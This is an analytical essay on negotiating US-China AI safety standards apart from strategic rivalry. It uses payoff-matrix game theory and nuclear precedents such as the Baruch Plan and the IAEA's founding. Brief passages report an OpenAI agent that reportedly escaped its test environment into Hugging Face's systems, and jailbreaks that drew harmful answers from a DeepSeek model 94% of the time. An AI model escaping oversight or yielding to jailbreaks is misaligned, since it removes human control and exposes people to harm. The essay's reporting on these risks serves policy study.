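# International AI safety standards kept apart from strategic rivalry: the nuclear and biosafety models

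## What does it mean to negotiate AI safety apart from strategic rivalry?

Supporters of negotiating AI safety apart from strategic rivalry want rival states, above all the United States and China, to agree on rules against the worst dangers of artificial intelligence while they keep competing for military, economic and technological advantage. A safety standard is an agreed rule or test for preventing serious harm from AI, such as a required evaluation, a limit or a duty to report incidents. Supporters usually argue from precedent. Daniel Castro, of the Washington think tank ITIF, for example, wrote in China Daily that the two countries should treat the safety of advanced AI as a shared goal, "much like nuclear reactor safety or pandemic surveillance".

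In May 2026 Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to open a government dialogue on AI, and in September they agreed on a channel for communicating about AI incidents. No agreement between the United States and China yet limits what either country may build.

### The systems and the dangers

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at any given time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines general-purpose AI as models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks, from writing text to operating a computer. Developers make them by running very large collections of data through specialised chips, which supply computing power, or compute. A leading model needs so much compute, data and skilled labour that building one from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, which only a few companies can afford.

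Lawmakers can also use compute to distinguish frontier models from others, because it can be counted in floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. South Korea and China both use a reference point near 10²⁶ operations (a hundred trillion trillion) in training, according to *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), an article from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP). The European Union's threshold is ten times lower. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of treaty proposals, found suggested thresholds as low as 10²¹. All these thresholds become outdated as better algorithms achieve the same ability with less compute.

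The AI abilities that cause concern are dual-use, meaning they serve both peaceful and harmful ends. A model that finds flaws in software helps owners repair them and intruders exploit them. In one competition that Bengio and colleagues cite, an AI agent, a system that acts with little human supervision, found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. Criminals and state-backed attackers already use such systems. Biology raises the same problem because models can give expert-level laboratory instructions. In 2025, several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. It is hard to judge how much the practical difficulty of making these weapons still holds novices back.

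Loss of control is a different kind of danger because it can happen without a malicious user. It means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. Using evidence up to the end of 2025, Bengio and colleagues judged that AI systems at that time lacked the abilities needed to cause loss of control but were improving at them.

Lesser accidents can cross borders too. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) describes a case in which an OpenAI agent, during testing, reportedly escaped into an environment belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An open Chinese model helped to contain it. Xiao, who is deputy director of a security-studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, worries most that a government short of time and distrustful of the other side might mistake such a malfunction for an attack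 and retaliate.

Authors disagree about what else the list should include. The Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank whose work the GCSP article describes, adds mass persuasion and manipulation. Scholefield and colleagues leave out effects on jobs, inequality and the environment because the treaties they review would do little about them. Xiao would put employment and the protection of children on the agenda because they may be the least sensitive subjects and so the easiest ones on which to show goodwill.

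Scholefield and colleagues collect three reasons not to leave AI safety entirely to national law. Harm from AI does not stay inside the country where the developer works. Checking on developers requires international cooperation, because the chips come from a global supply chain. And states that fear falling behind may neglect safety. Open-weight models make the first problem worse, because once a developer publishes a model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour), nobody can recall them, and users anywhere can remove the safeguards more easily. Only the third reason comes from rivalry itself, so the first two would remain even if all states were friendly.

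Even people who favour talks think national law matters a great deal. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026), a China specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, expects the most important decisions to be made within each country, out of self-interest. He calls this "AI safety in parallel" and sees a smaller role for diplomacy in helping each side improve at safety and learn more about the other.

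### Four kinds of agreement

An "AI safety agreement" can be any of four quite different things, and a government may welcome one and refuse another.

Technical standards are common definitions, tests and procedures that engineers in any country can follow. The International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission, for example, run a joint subcommittee that writes them for AI. Such standards are voluntary until a law or a contract requires them, so they are the easiest kind to agree on. This is part of Castro's case that China and the United States can cooperate on technical safety without shared laws or matching regulations, as summarized in ITIF's *China US Can Compete and Cooperate on AI* (2025).

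A confidence-building measure is a modest step, such as a hotline or advance notice, that reduces misunderstanding without limiting what either side may build. The incident channel of September 2026 is one example. Three weeks before that summit, Xiao had proposed similar emergency contact points in the relevant agencies, which could later grow into a fuller crisis system.

Arms control binds the rivals themselves, and each accepts a limit because the other does. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, works through an example in which the NATO states and China agree on a maximum amount of compute for training an AI model. Finke points out that AI would still advance under the cap through better data and algorithms. Such an agreement depends far more than a hotline does on verification, meaning any way one party checks that another is keeping its word.

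Nonproliferation is an agreement to keep a dangerous technology from states or groups that do not yet have it, as in the nuclear treaty of 1968. Under that treaty, the International Atomic Energy Agency uses declarations, accounting and inspections, together called safeguards, to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. In May 2026, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Washington and Beijing would establish a protocol to keep the most advanced AI models away from terrorists and other rogue actors.

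Whether an AI safety agreement is separate from strategic rivalry depends a lot on whom it excludes. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) includes a plan for a "Secure Chips Agreement", which would keep American adversaries, China most of all, from buying or building state-of-the-art AI chips. Its members could fairly call this nonproliferation, while China would just as fairly call it a move in the rivalry. The paper treats a deal between the two powers as a separate possibility, "a new START for AI", named after the treaties by which the United States and Russia limited their strategic nuclear weapons and monitored each other. So "the nuclear model" may refer either to an agreement with China or to one that other countries make to restrict it.

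Some authors arrange the four kinds as steps. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) sets out a path that starts with secure communication channels between senior officials, moves to information exchanges and shared research, and ends in a formal agreement. Sheehan does not aim for a formal agreement and treats binding agreements as a bonus.

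States also have to choose a legal form. Scholefield and colleagues distinguish ordinary treaties from framework conventions, in which states first agree on general aims and add the details in later protocols, and from "soft law", the voluntary codes and standards that states can adopt without ratification.

### Four forms of separation

Separation means negotiating AI safety without trading it for concessions on chips, tariffs, territory or other disputes. The opposite is issue linkage, where agreement on one matter depends on concessions in another. Governments can keep safety separate in four ways, and can use one without the others.

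Negotiators can narrow the subject to catastrophic risks. The Strategic Foresight Group would use compute thresholds only to prevent its four "ultimate risks", not to regulate AI in general. Xiao would begin with a narrower subject, misuse by terrorists and criminals, where neither government is the suspect. According to China's account of the September talks, reported in *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026), Xi similarly told Trump that the two countries could jointly prevent the "misuse and abuse" of AI.

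*How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), from the American research organisation RAND, sorts subjects by a different test, capability spillover, which is the gain in a model's general performance that can come with a safety technique or with shared safety knowledge. It rates nontechnical subjects, such as risk management frameworks and the "red lines" at which a system's behaviour becomes alarming, as less likely to help a rival than technical ones. The two tests can conflict on a subject such as how to detect a model's ability to design a pathogen, which is plainly a catastrophic-risk subject but also a technical one.

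Separation by forum means moving the talks from a summit to a technical body, such as a standards committee, which meets on its own calendar and has no tariffs on its agenda. By contrast, the White House announced the incident channel at the end of a summit, along with Chinese purchases of American coal, better tariff treatment for $30 billion of goods in each direction and two pandas for an American zoo, according to *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026). This doesn't show that either side traded coal or tariffs for the channel, but announcing it alongside other deals leaves it more exposed if those deals break down.

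Governments can also send scientists and regulators in place of trade negotiators. Much of this happens in unofficial dialogue between experts, which diplomats call Track 2, or Track 1.5 when officials attend in a private capacity. Xiao wants protected venues for these talks, online or in third countries, where researchers can disagree openly without worrying that taking part will make their next trip abroad harder. But scientists cannot commit a state to anything. Xiao describes an "expertise-authority gap" in which companies, universities and specialist groups hold much of the knowledge about frontier risks, while governments hold the power to decide.

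The strictest form of separation keeps safety out of bargaining over other issues. The same delegation may discuss both safety and trade in the same building, as long as nobody offers concessions on one in return for concessions on the other. Sheehan insists on this, arguing that if Chinese officials only want to exchange more work on safety for looser American controls on chip exports, the Americans should walk away, because a government that takes up safety as a concession will do it half-heartedly.

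Xiao's position is harder to classify. Xiao proposes no trade, but writes that the dialogue would go better if governments avoided new sanctions or technology restrictions just before it. An American official could reasonably see this as a condition for the talks, while a Chinese official could reasonably see it as ordinary good manners. Precedent also supports the strict rule less clearly than one might expect, since states accepted restraint under the nuclear treaty in return for access to peaceful technology.

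### Safety, security and a disputed boundary

To separate safety by subject, negotiators need to know where safety ends, and the word alone doesn't make that clear. In *此安全非彼安全* (*Not All anquan Is the Same*), Zhao (2026) uses a distinction from the engineers Bloomfield and Rushby, in which safety concerns the harm a system may do to its surroundings and security concerns the harm that threats in the surroundings may do to the system. Chinese engineers have long used one word, *anquan*, for both, and Zhao, who works at Wuhan University, wants them to adopt a second word.

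Biologists make a related distinction. Biosafety is protection against accidental infection or release, and biosecurity is protection against theft, misuse or deliberate release.

Safety and security overlap, however, even though they have separate names. An attacker who breaks into a train's control system has caused a security failure, and if the brakes then fail, a safety failure as well. The connection is tighter with AI, because someone who steals a model's weights can remove its safeguards. A safety agreement that ignored theft would therefore protect very little. But intelligence services also work to prevent theft, and they do not explain their methods to rivals.

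Governments have moved the boundary to suit themselves. In February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle, the minister responsible, said that its work would not change. But the UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, announced a new team on criminal misuse and put bias and freedom of speech outside the institute's focus. In June 2025 the American AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* lists among its tasks assessing adversaries' AI systems and helping to "ensure US dominance of international AI standards". The agency is therefore expected to compete over technical standards, even though they look like the most neutral of the four kinds of agreement.

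Chinese regulators treat political content as a matter of AI safety. Alex Colville's *How China Sees AI Safety* (China Media Project, 2025) examines standards that China's internet regulator issued in March 2025. They require developers to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, refresh it monthly and guard against 31 main risks, with violations of "core socialist values" at the top of the list. One set of sample questions tests whether a model recognises that advocating human rights can threaten state power. Ten of the 17 Chinese companies that had signed a safety pledge the previous December contributed to the standards, so Colville doubts that "safety" in the pledge means what foreign readers think it means.

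This is good evidence about chatbots inside China, but weaker evidence about whether Chinese officials would agree on engineered pathogens or runaway systems. Colville supports dialogue on catastrophic risks. The evidence is still a strong reason not to sign a general promise of "safe AI", because each government could keep it under its own definition of "safe".

Negotiators can avoid the word "safety" by naming particular harms, as the Strategic Foresight Group does, but then they have to define those harms. Even the name of the technology is open to negotiation. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said after the September summit that the two leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

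Chinese and American experts have begun comparing their terms for AI risks. In February 2025, CISS, a centre at Tsinghua University, and the Brookings Institution held the twelfth round of a Track 2 dialogue in Munich. The two sides put forward 20 terms and exchanged definitions of nine, according to CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025). CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2026) found no established definition of "loss of control" in Chinese writing on AI. Chinese authors generally take it to mean whatever falls short of control. A duty to report every loss of control would therefore not specify which incidents to report until the two governments had agreed on what control is.

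## Why might rivals gain from keeping safety out of their competition?

A runaway AI system can harm two rival governments even if they define "loss of control" differently. Supporters of separating safety from rivalry argue that governments do not need shared values to address this common danger, and that they are more likely to act if neither can demand concessions in return.

### Shared danger, different values

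Harm from AI crosses borders, so a safeguard missing in one country puts people in other countries at risk. Knight and Singer (2026), in *America and China Can Make AI Safer*, cite US government research on R1-0528, an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Standard jailbreaks (techniques for getting past a model's safety controls) drew harmful responses from it 94% of the time, against 8% for comparable American systems. The US government is not a neutral judge of Chinese models, and newer Chinese models have since come out. But even a much smaller gap would matter to Americans, because criminals in the United States can download Chinese models.

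The Chinese Communist Party probably fears its own companies less than an American company that rushes out an uncontrollable model under pressure from investors, according to the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026). This is a Washington think tank's inference, not a statement from Chinese leaders. The think tank also points out that a rogue system that caused chaos across China could threaten the party's hold on power. Chinese leaders could therefore have a good enough reason to cooperate on AI safety, even though few Americans would share that reason.

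Brundage and Werner (2025), in *America First Meets Safety First*, sort the two countries' interests by how extreme the outcome is. Both countries want humanity to survive, but their interests differ on outcomes between the best and the worst, especially over relative gains and the distribution of power. Brundage and Werner thought that Donald Trump might find an agreement easier to reach than his predecessor had, because in his first term he made deals based more on shared interests than on shared values. They do not think anyone can neatly assign all capabilities to competition and all safety to cooperation, because the same event often affects both.

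Knight and Singer compare AI with aviation, where Boeing and Airbus compete for customers while following shared safety standards. The comparison shows that competition and common standards can coexist, but it is weaker evidence about the United States and China. Boeing and Airbus are companies, their home governments are mostly allies, and nobody expects a safer airliner to give a country a decisive military advantage. AI models also keep changing after release, and people use them in ways their developers never foresaw. The comparison therefore supports shared testing methods much better than shared limits on what a state may build.

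Knight and Singer's other example is China's response to human gene editing. In 2018 the scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of newborn twins. The Chinese government first hailed the work, then punished him after an international outcry. It then outlawed unauthorised editing of the human germline (the cells that pass genes to offspring) and set up a national ethics committee. In Knight and Singer's account, China did this without getting a concession in return. But the ban put China at little disadvantage in its competition with the United States, and Knight and Singer vouch only for the written rules, not for their enforcement.

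### How safety becomes a bargaining chip

Before the September 2026 talks, the Bloomberg columnist Thorbecke wrote in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (2026) that governments must insulate the talks from the rest of the economic contest. She did not want tariff truces or chip access "bartered for promises on risks that know no borders".

Under the best-known trade of this sort, "chips for safety", the United States would ease its export controls on advanced AI chips and China would promise stronger safety measures. In a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment, *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, Singer (2026) argues that Washington should reject any such deal, and that a grand bargain to end AI competition is neither realistic nor desirable. The main evidence is the first official US-China dialogue on AI, held in Geneva in 2024. The Americans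 brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted the export controls lifted, and they made little progress on either subject.

Offering concessions in exchange for safety measures gives a government that would have tested its models anyway a reason to hold back until it gets something in return. Chris McGuire, who worked on chip controls in the Biden administration, thinks China already sees American interest in talks as a chance to extract concessions, as Domino Theory reported in May 2026. The safety measures would also depend on the concessions, so Beijing could stop testing if Washington later tightened its chip controls. And the concessions may achieve little, because a laboratory can run every test on an agreed list without trying hard to find anything, which is the half-heartedness Sheehan warns about.

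Bargaining over a rule can also weaken its credibility. In August 2025 Trump allowed Nvidia and AMD to sell certain AI chips to China in exchange for 15% of the revenue. Fortune (2025) wrote that this made the export controls "something like a bargaining chip". Chatham House's *Trump’s AI chip deal with Nvidia and AMD sets a dangerous precedent* (2025) argued that the levy would do nothing for American security and would make it harder to believe that the controls were necessary. A government that offered to relax a safety rule in exchange for something else would raise the same doubt about whether the rule was necessary.

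In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) keep safety talks separate from export controls. They would not give China chips in return for limits on its open models, nor would they let American officials use the talks to hold back Chinese AI, a task they leave to export controls. McGuire wants much tighter controls than they do, but he agrees that the dialogue should leave controls out. Separation therefore allows people who disagree about chips to support the same talks.

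November 2026 provided a small test of whether the US and China could keep AI safety separate from their rivalry. A scandal at Nvidia had increased the pressure in Washington for tighter controls, and Thorbecke wrote that the scandal had extinguished "already faint hopes" for cooperation on safety. MacCarthy (2026), in *Despite Huang Scandal, US-China AI Safety Dialogue Still Seems on Track*, predicted that the dialogue would survive. On 16 November the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese entities rent in overseas data centres. Three days later Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that the two had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions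 that use AI, and that this had "nothing to do with competition".

MacCarthy's prediction was the better one, but this was an easy test. MacCarthy and Schonander describe a similar 2024 statement by Xi and Joe Biden affirming human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The governments negotiated when and where to announce it, but each already had its own reasons for the policy. A limit that required either side to give up something it wanted would be much harder to keep separate from a dispute over chips.

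### A worked example

The following example is invented, and its numbers are not estimates. Two states, A and B, each choose either to restrain their AI development or to race. Leaving disasters aside, they receive these payoffs:

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **A races** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If either state races, a disaster follows with probability p and lowers each state's payoff by 10. Each state's expected payoff is therefore 10p lower unless both show restraint.

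If B restrains, A gets 3 by restraining and 4 − 10p by racing, so racing is better for A when p is below 0.1. If B races, A gets −10p by restraining and 1 − 10p by racing, so racing is better for A whatever p is, because B has already created the danger. When p is below 0.1, then, A should race no matter what it expects B to do, and B should do the same. The result is a prisoner's dilemma in which, at p = 0.05, both race and get 0.5 each instead of the 3 each they would get if both restrained.

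When p is above 0.1, A's best choice depends on what it expects. Let q be the chance that B restrains:

- Restraining gives A an average of 3q − 10p(1 − q).
- Racing gives A an average of 4q + (1 − q) − 10p, which equals 1 + 3q − 10p.

Restraint always loses A one point, and it saves A 10p points only if B also restrains, which A expects with probability q. Restraining therefore beats racing by 10pq − 1, so A should restrain if q is at least 1/(10p). At p = 0.2, A needs to see at least a one-half chance that B will restrain. At p = 0.3, a one-third chance is enough. The game is now a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt, in which mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable because neither state gains by changing course alone.

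The example also shows how much damage pessimism can do. If A puts the chance that B will show restraint below one in ten, A does better by racing even if disaster is certain. On 8 September 2026 Bessent rejected a pause in AI development, saying "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." In the example's terms, he was putting q close to zero.

Talks can raise q without changing any of the payoffs. Sheehan expects leaders who know nothing about the other side's safeguards to assume there are none. Dialogue often shows whether the other side's officials have thought seriously about a risk, though it would not show that they are honest. Keeping safety talks separate from trade matters because a tariff dispute could otherwise shut them down and remove this source of information. But talks can also lower q. If A learns that B is racing, A races with more confidence than before.

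### What published models add

Researchers who have modelled a race to superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human performance at nearly everything of economic value, disagree about which of the two games it is. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) argues that it is a trust dilemma. In its example, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build one if America does not. If American leaders think the two outcomes equally bad, they will build, but they would hold back if they put the chance of China building one below 10%. The paper concludes that checks on an agreement could make restraint worthwhile even if they were far from perfect.

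Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, let two states differ in capability and choose between pausing and racing. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner, and racing to a win carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, a figure they base on surveys of AI researchers. They then work out how costly the catastrophe must be, compared with a safe win, before pausing pays. For equally capable rivals in a winner-takes-all contest with little technological uncertainty (W = 1 and σ = 0.1 in their notation), their formulas give two thresholds:

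- When the cost is below about 1.6, both states race.
- Between about 1.6 and 8.9, each state does best to copy the other, as in a trust dilemma.
- Above about 8.9, a state does best to pause even if its rival races.

The invented example has no equivalent of the upper threshold, because any racing in it brings the full danger. In Roussel and colleagues' model, the danger depends on how the winner behaved, so a state that pauses and still wins averts the catastrophe. The size of the prize also matters in their model. If the loser keeps 30% of the value of winning, the lower threshold falls from about 1.6 to 0.8.

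*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) starts from different assumptions and reaches the opposite conclusion, that universal acceleration is the only stable outcome. It points out that leaders may treat falling behind as certain and immediate, and catastrophe as merely possible and distant. The disagreement is about payoffs and beliefs, so more game theory will not settle it. Two people who put p at 0.02 and 0.3 can both reason correctly and recommend opposite policies.

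Rivals might still agree on smaller steps. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of tests for AI models based on game theory, treats capability races as prisoner's dilemmas but the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. Marina Zhang and Yuejin Du also call the race a prisoner's dilemma in the University of Technology Sydney's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026), but they think both countries gain from containing AI-enabled cyber incidents before these spread through shared software. The United States could cooperate on that without trusting China, sharing its best models or slowing down.

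The invented example leaves out a great deal:

- **Time.** The states choose once. Real governments can watch each other, respond and change their minds.
- **Other players.** Roussel and colleagues expect that adding more states would make a pause harder to sustain.
- **Domestic politics.** A government is not one person. An American president faces an election cycle of four years, and companies race each other inside both countries.
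- **Partial measures.** A state can continue development while spending more on safety, which is what most supporters of dialogue want.
- **Uncertainty about p.** Both states know p and agree on it, while real governments have to guess, and may guess differently.
- **Cheating.** Neither state can pretend to restrain while it races in secret.

### Would a wider bargain work better?

When p is below 0.1 in the example, dialogue cannot produce restraint, because a state does better by racing even if it fully trusts its rival. This is the best argument for issue linkage, which *Endogenous Strategic Issue Linkage in International Negotiations* (Carraro and Marchiori, 2004) lists among the most popular proposals for getting large groups of countries to cooperate.

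To see how linkage works in the example, suppose a trade agreement gives each state an extra 0.5 as long as it restrains itself. Restraint then loses a state only half a point, so it can be the better choice once p reaches 0.05. At p = 0.2, it is the better choice if there is at least a one-quarter chance that the other side will restrain itself too. If the trade agreement is worth more than 1, restraint is better whatever the other side does, even with no risk of disaster.

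Several AI proposals already rely on linkage. Some of those that Scholefield and colleagues review would share AI resources and technology with states that are not at the frontier, to bring them into an agreement. Others would make members restrict trade in AI products with states that lack a safety certificate. The nuclear treaty of 1968 also relied on linkage, and anyone who cites it in favour of separation has to explain that.

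Sebastian Mallaby, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the United States should consider loosening its chip export controls if that would secure a nonproliferation agreement with China, though he would not drop them unilaterally. He told The Wire China in May 2026 that China had built powerful AI despite the controls and was only about six months behind. In his view, the controls had therefore done little for the United States, while open Chinese models would eventually give criminals and terrorists dangerous abilities. Under the agreement he has in mind, both governments would review models before release, much as drug regulators review medicines, and would prevent the most capable ones from being published as open weights.

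McGuire answers that the shortage of chips will hurt China more as AI development needs more compute. On that view, Mallaby wants to trade away an advantage just as it is becoming more valuable. MacCarthy doubts the trade for nearly the opposite reason. He thinks that Chinese authorities do not want to depend on American chips at all, because Washington could cut them off at any time, so offering the chips would gain little on safety. Bessent's remarks after the Shenzhen meeting support this view. He said that China had placed few orders for the H200, the best Nvidia chip it could buy under licence.

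Chips are also an unusual concession because they affect the AI race directly. Soybeans or lower tariffs from the United States would make China richer without speeding up its AI laboratories, while chips would give China more capacity to race if the agreement failed. So someone who accepts linkage in general can still reject trading chips for safety, and could sensibly look for a concession unrelated to AI.

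Economists' findings on linking issues in negotiations are mixed. *Issue Linkage and Issue Tie-in in Multilateral Negotiations* (2001) models countries connected by trade and cross-border pollution, and finds that linking the two issues makes cooperation more viable in only some cases. According to Vaaßen's summary, Tollison and Willett argued in 1979 that linkage helps when states cannot compensate each other directly but becomes burdensome when many parties or interests are involved. The United States and China are only two parties, which favours linkage, but each contains chipmakers, AI companies, exporters and security agencies with different interests.

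MacCarthy and Schonander avoid the problem by saying that the dialogue "should not be a negotiation" and adopting Sheehan's idea of safety in parallel. This works for testing methods and incident reports, because a government gains from better tests whether or not its rival runs them. It doesn't help with a limit that a state would accept only if its rival did too. Supporters of separation can still have such a limit if each side offers only its own restraint in exchange for the other's. But if the danger looks too small to make that exchange worthwhile, they have to choose between linking the limit to other issues and having no limit.

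### Relative gains and the power to write rules

So far, each state in the example has cared only about its own payoff, but rivals also care about how they compare with each other. Suppose A counts every point B receives as a loss of one-fifth of a point for itself. Restraint is then worthwhile for A only if q is at least 1/(5p), twice the earlier threshold. At p = 0.3, A needs a two-thirds chance that B will show restraint, and at p = 0.2 it must be certain. If A cared only about its lead over B, it would ignore the disaster, because both states would lose the same amount.

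The usual reply is that a catastrophe can be too large for relative position to matter, and the arithmetic supports this for any state that cares at all about its own fate. If the harm from the disaster is 100 instead of 10, the same mildly envious A should show restraint at p = 0.2 when it sees just a one-in-ten chance that B will. Concern for relative gains is therefore a strong objection to cooperating on moderate harms but a weak one when extinction is at stake. Brundage and Werner's division of interests has the same implication, which favours keeping the subject of the talks narrow.

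Another reply is that a country can keep its lead while talking to its rival. McGuire wants the United States to extend its lead as far as possible while holding a targeted dialogue. The AI company Anthropic has argued that if Chinese models catch up, companies in both countries will rush their releases. Bessent doubted that the same discussions would be happening if China were far ahead. According to Domino Theory, Paul Triolo, a partner at the advisory firm DGA Group, objects that publicly treating Chinese progress as illegitimate makes technical dialogue harder.

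Roussel and colleagues' model gives each side some support. A lead makes the leader more willing to pause but the follower less willing, because a follower that also pauses will probably lose. The follower will join a pause only if the harm from a catastrophe would be large enough. With the same settings as before, that threshold rises from about 1.6 when the rivals are equal towards 4.2 as the gap widens. A large American lead might therefore make Washington more willing to restrain itself and Beijing less so.

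Two sides that both want a common standard may still disagree about which one. Game theorists call this a battle of the sexes, in which each player prefers agreement to disagreement but would rather agree on its own favourite. McGuire, for example, wants the United States to use its lead to develop the rules it thinks best and then push China to adopt them. Thorbecke reports that Beijing sees the writing of rules as a source of geopolitical power and has proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization of its own.

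A rule that sounds neutral can also affect the two countries unequally. Almost all Chinese models are open, while the leading American laboratories mostly keep theirs closed. A ban on publishing the weights of dangerous models would apply to everyone, but at present it would restrict China far more. For this reason, MacCarthy and Schonander favor discussing how to make open models safer without pressing China to give them up. Mallaby thinks any agreement must include a move away from open weights. Both positions are defensible on safety grounds, so a Chinese official could not easily tell whether a proposed rule was meant to improve safety or to gain a competitive advantage.

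Thorbecke proposes seeking guardrails that both sides can accept instead of trying to make China accept American rules. A social media post from the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV, which observers widely read as setting out China's conditions for the September talks, proposed two tests. Negotiators should distinguish genuine security threats from technological competition, and the United States should show that any rules bind its own companies equally. The Center for American Progress thinks Washington could largely meet the second test already, because it has held back releases by Anthropic and OpenAI while leaving Chinese open models alone. To begin meeting the first, the think tank suggests agreeing on a narrow definition of a "genuine security threat" and widening it later.

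## How did nuclear rivals agree on nonproliferation and reactor safety?

The United States and the Soviet Union reached very different kinds of nuclear agreements during the Cold War. The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) aims to stop more states from acquiring nuclear weapons, while the conventions that followed the 1986 Chernobyl accident deal with reactor safety. An earlier and far more ambitious plan to remove the dangerous parts of atomic energy from national control failed within two years.

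### The Baruch Plan

In mid-1946 only the United States had atomic bombs, about half a dozen of them. The United Nations had just created an Atomic Energy Commission to find a way to limit atomic energy to peaceful uses. Goldschmidt, who had been a scientific adviser to the French delegation, describes the commission's talks in *A forerunner of the NPT?*.

The American position came from a report issued by Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, and David Lilienthal, who ran a public power authority. They argued that a ban on atomic weapons would not hold even with inspections, because a government could turn peaceful plants to military use. They therefore wanted an international authority to own the world's fissile material (the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction) and run every plant that a state could easily convert to making bombs. The United States would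 hand over its know-how first, then its plants and material, and its weapons last.

Acheson and Lilienthal had left enforcement out of the plan to avoid suggesting mistrust of the Soviet Union, according to OSTI's *International Control*, a US government history. Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the plan in June 1946, added guaranteed penalties for violators, which no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. The Soviet Union had made the veto a condition of joining the United Nations a year earlier.

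Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. States would ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, and each would then police itself under its own laws. The Americans, who relied on the bomb to offset Soviet divisions in Europe, wanted the Soviet Union opened to inspectors before they disarmed. The Soviets relied on keeping the location of their factories secret to protect against an atomic attack, so they wanted the Americans to disarm first. In December the commission approved the plan's principles by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet veto in the Security Council kept the plan from going any further.

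These talks took place in a specialised forum, and the scientists involved agreed that control was technically feasible. Supporters of separation recommend both features, but neither helped much because the bomb was itself at the centre of the rivalry.

Better terms might not have helped either. In August 1945 Stalin had launched a crash programme to build a bomb, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on his papers. His foreign minister, Molotov, denounced the plan as a way to keep the American monopoly. But when a Soviet scientific adviser warned that Moscow appeared to oppose all verification, Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international control. He followed the talks closely, though perhaps he did not think an agreement was possible or even desirable. Decades later, Gromyko said he was certain Stalin would never have given up his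 own bomb.

In June 1947 the Soviet Union proposed a plan much closer to today's system, in which states would keep their own nuclear industries and an international commission would inspect them periodically, check their accounts and investigate suspected violations. Goldschmidt wrote to colleagues at the time that the chance of an agreement had risen from one in ten thousand to perhaps one in fifty. But the Soviet Union still insisted that the weapons ban take effect first, and the Western majority rejected the plan in April 1948.

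Goldschmidt helped write the rejection, which called it completely unrealistic to expect any nation to renounce atomic weapons without assurance that all others would be prevented from making them. By 1986, he observed, 127 states had renounced them without that assurance by joining the NPT. He wondered whether he had helped to kill a unique chance, but he also thought Moscow might have made the offer because it was sure of a refusal.

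### An agency that bound neither power

The next attempt was much less ambitious. In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed an international agency to spread the peaceful uses of the atom, and in May 1954 his secretary of state told Molotov that the agency was not meant to control atomic weapons. The Soviet government was sceptical but came to see the agency as a source of influence and scientific contacts, and as a way to stop the Americans from dominating civil nuclear technology.

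Twelve states, including both superpowers, presented a draft statute for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in autumn 1956. The statute opened for signature in the week the Hungarian uprising began, and the agency came into being on 29 July 1957, according to the IAEA. Bechhoefer (1959), in *Negotiating the Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency*, thought the most significant thing about the negotiations was that they succeeded at all.

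The rivals succeeded partly because neither superpower gave up a weapon or had to admit an inspector. The University of Vienna's *The IAEA's Early History* describes how resistance came instead from developing countries, which feared that safeguards would divide the world into atomic "haves" and "have-nots", and Moscow backed them.

In its first years the agency had "no safeguards and nothing to safeguard", in the words of Fischer, who directed its external relations for two decades. Its first safeguarded facility was a Japanese research reactor in 1959, and its first inspection took place in Norway in 1962, according to KAS, a German political foundation. But when the superpowers later wanted someone to check compliance with a nonproliferation treaty, they had an inspectorate to build on. An AI body that begins with little to do could be useful in the same way if governments later give it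 work.

### Two identical drafts in the middle of a war

By the early 1960s the US government expected many more countries to acquire nuclear weapons. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, thought eight more might have them by 1973, including Sweden, Australia, Japan and Germany. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* describes the superpowers' response as a "tacit partnership" to limit the spread.

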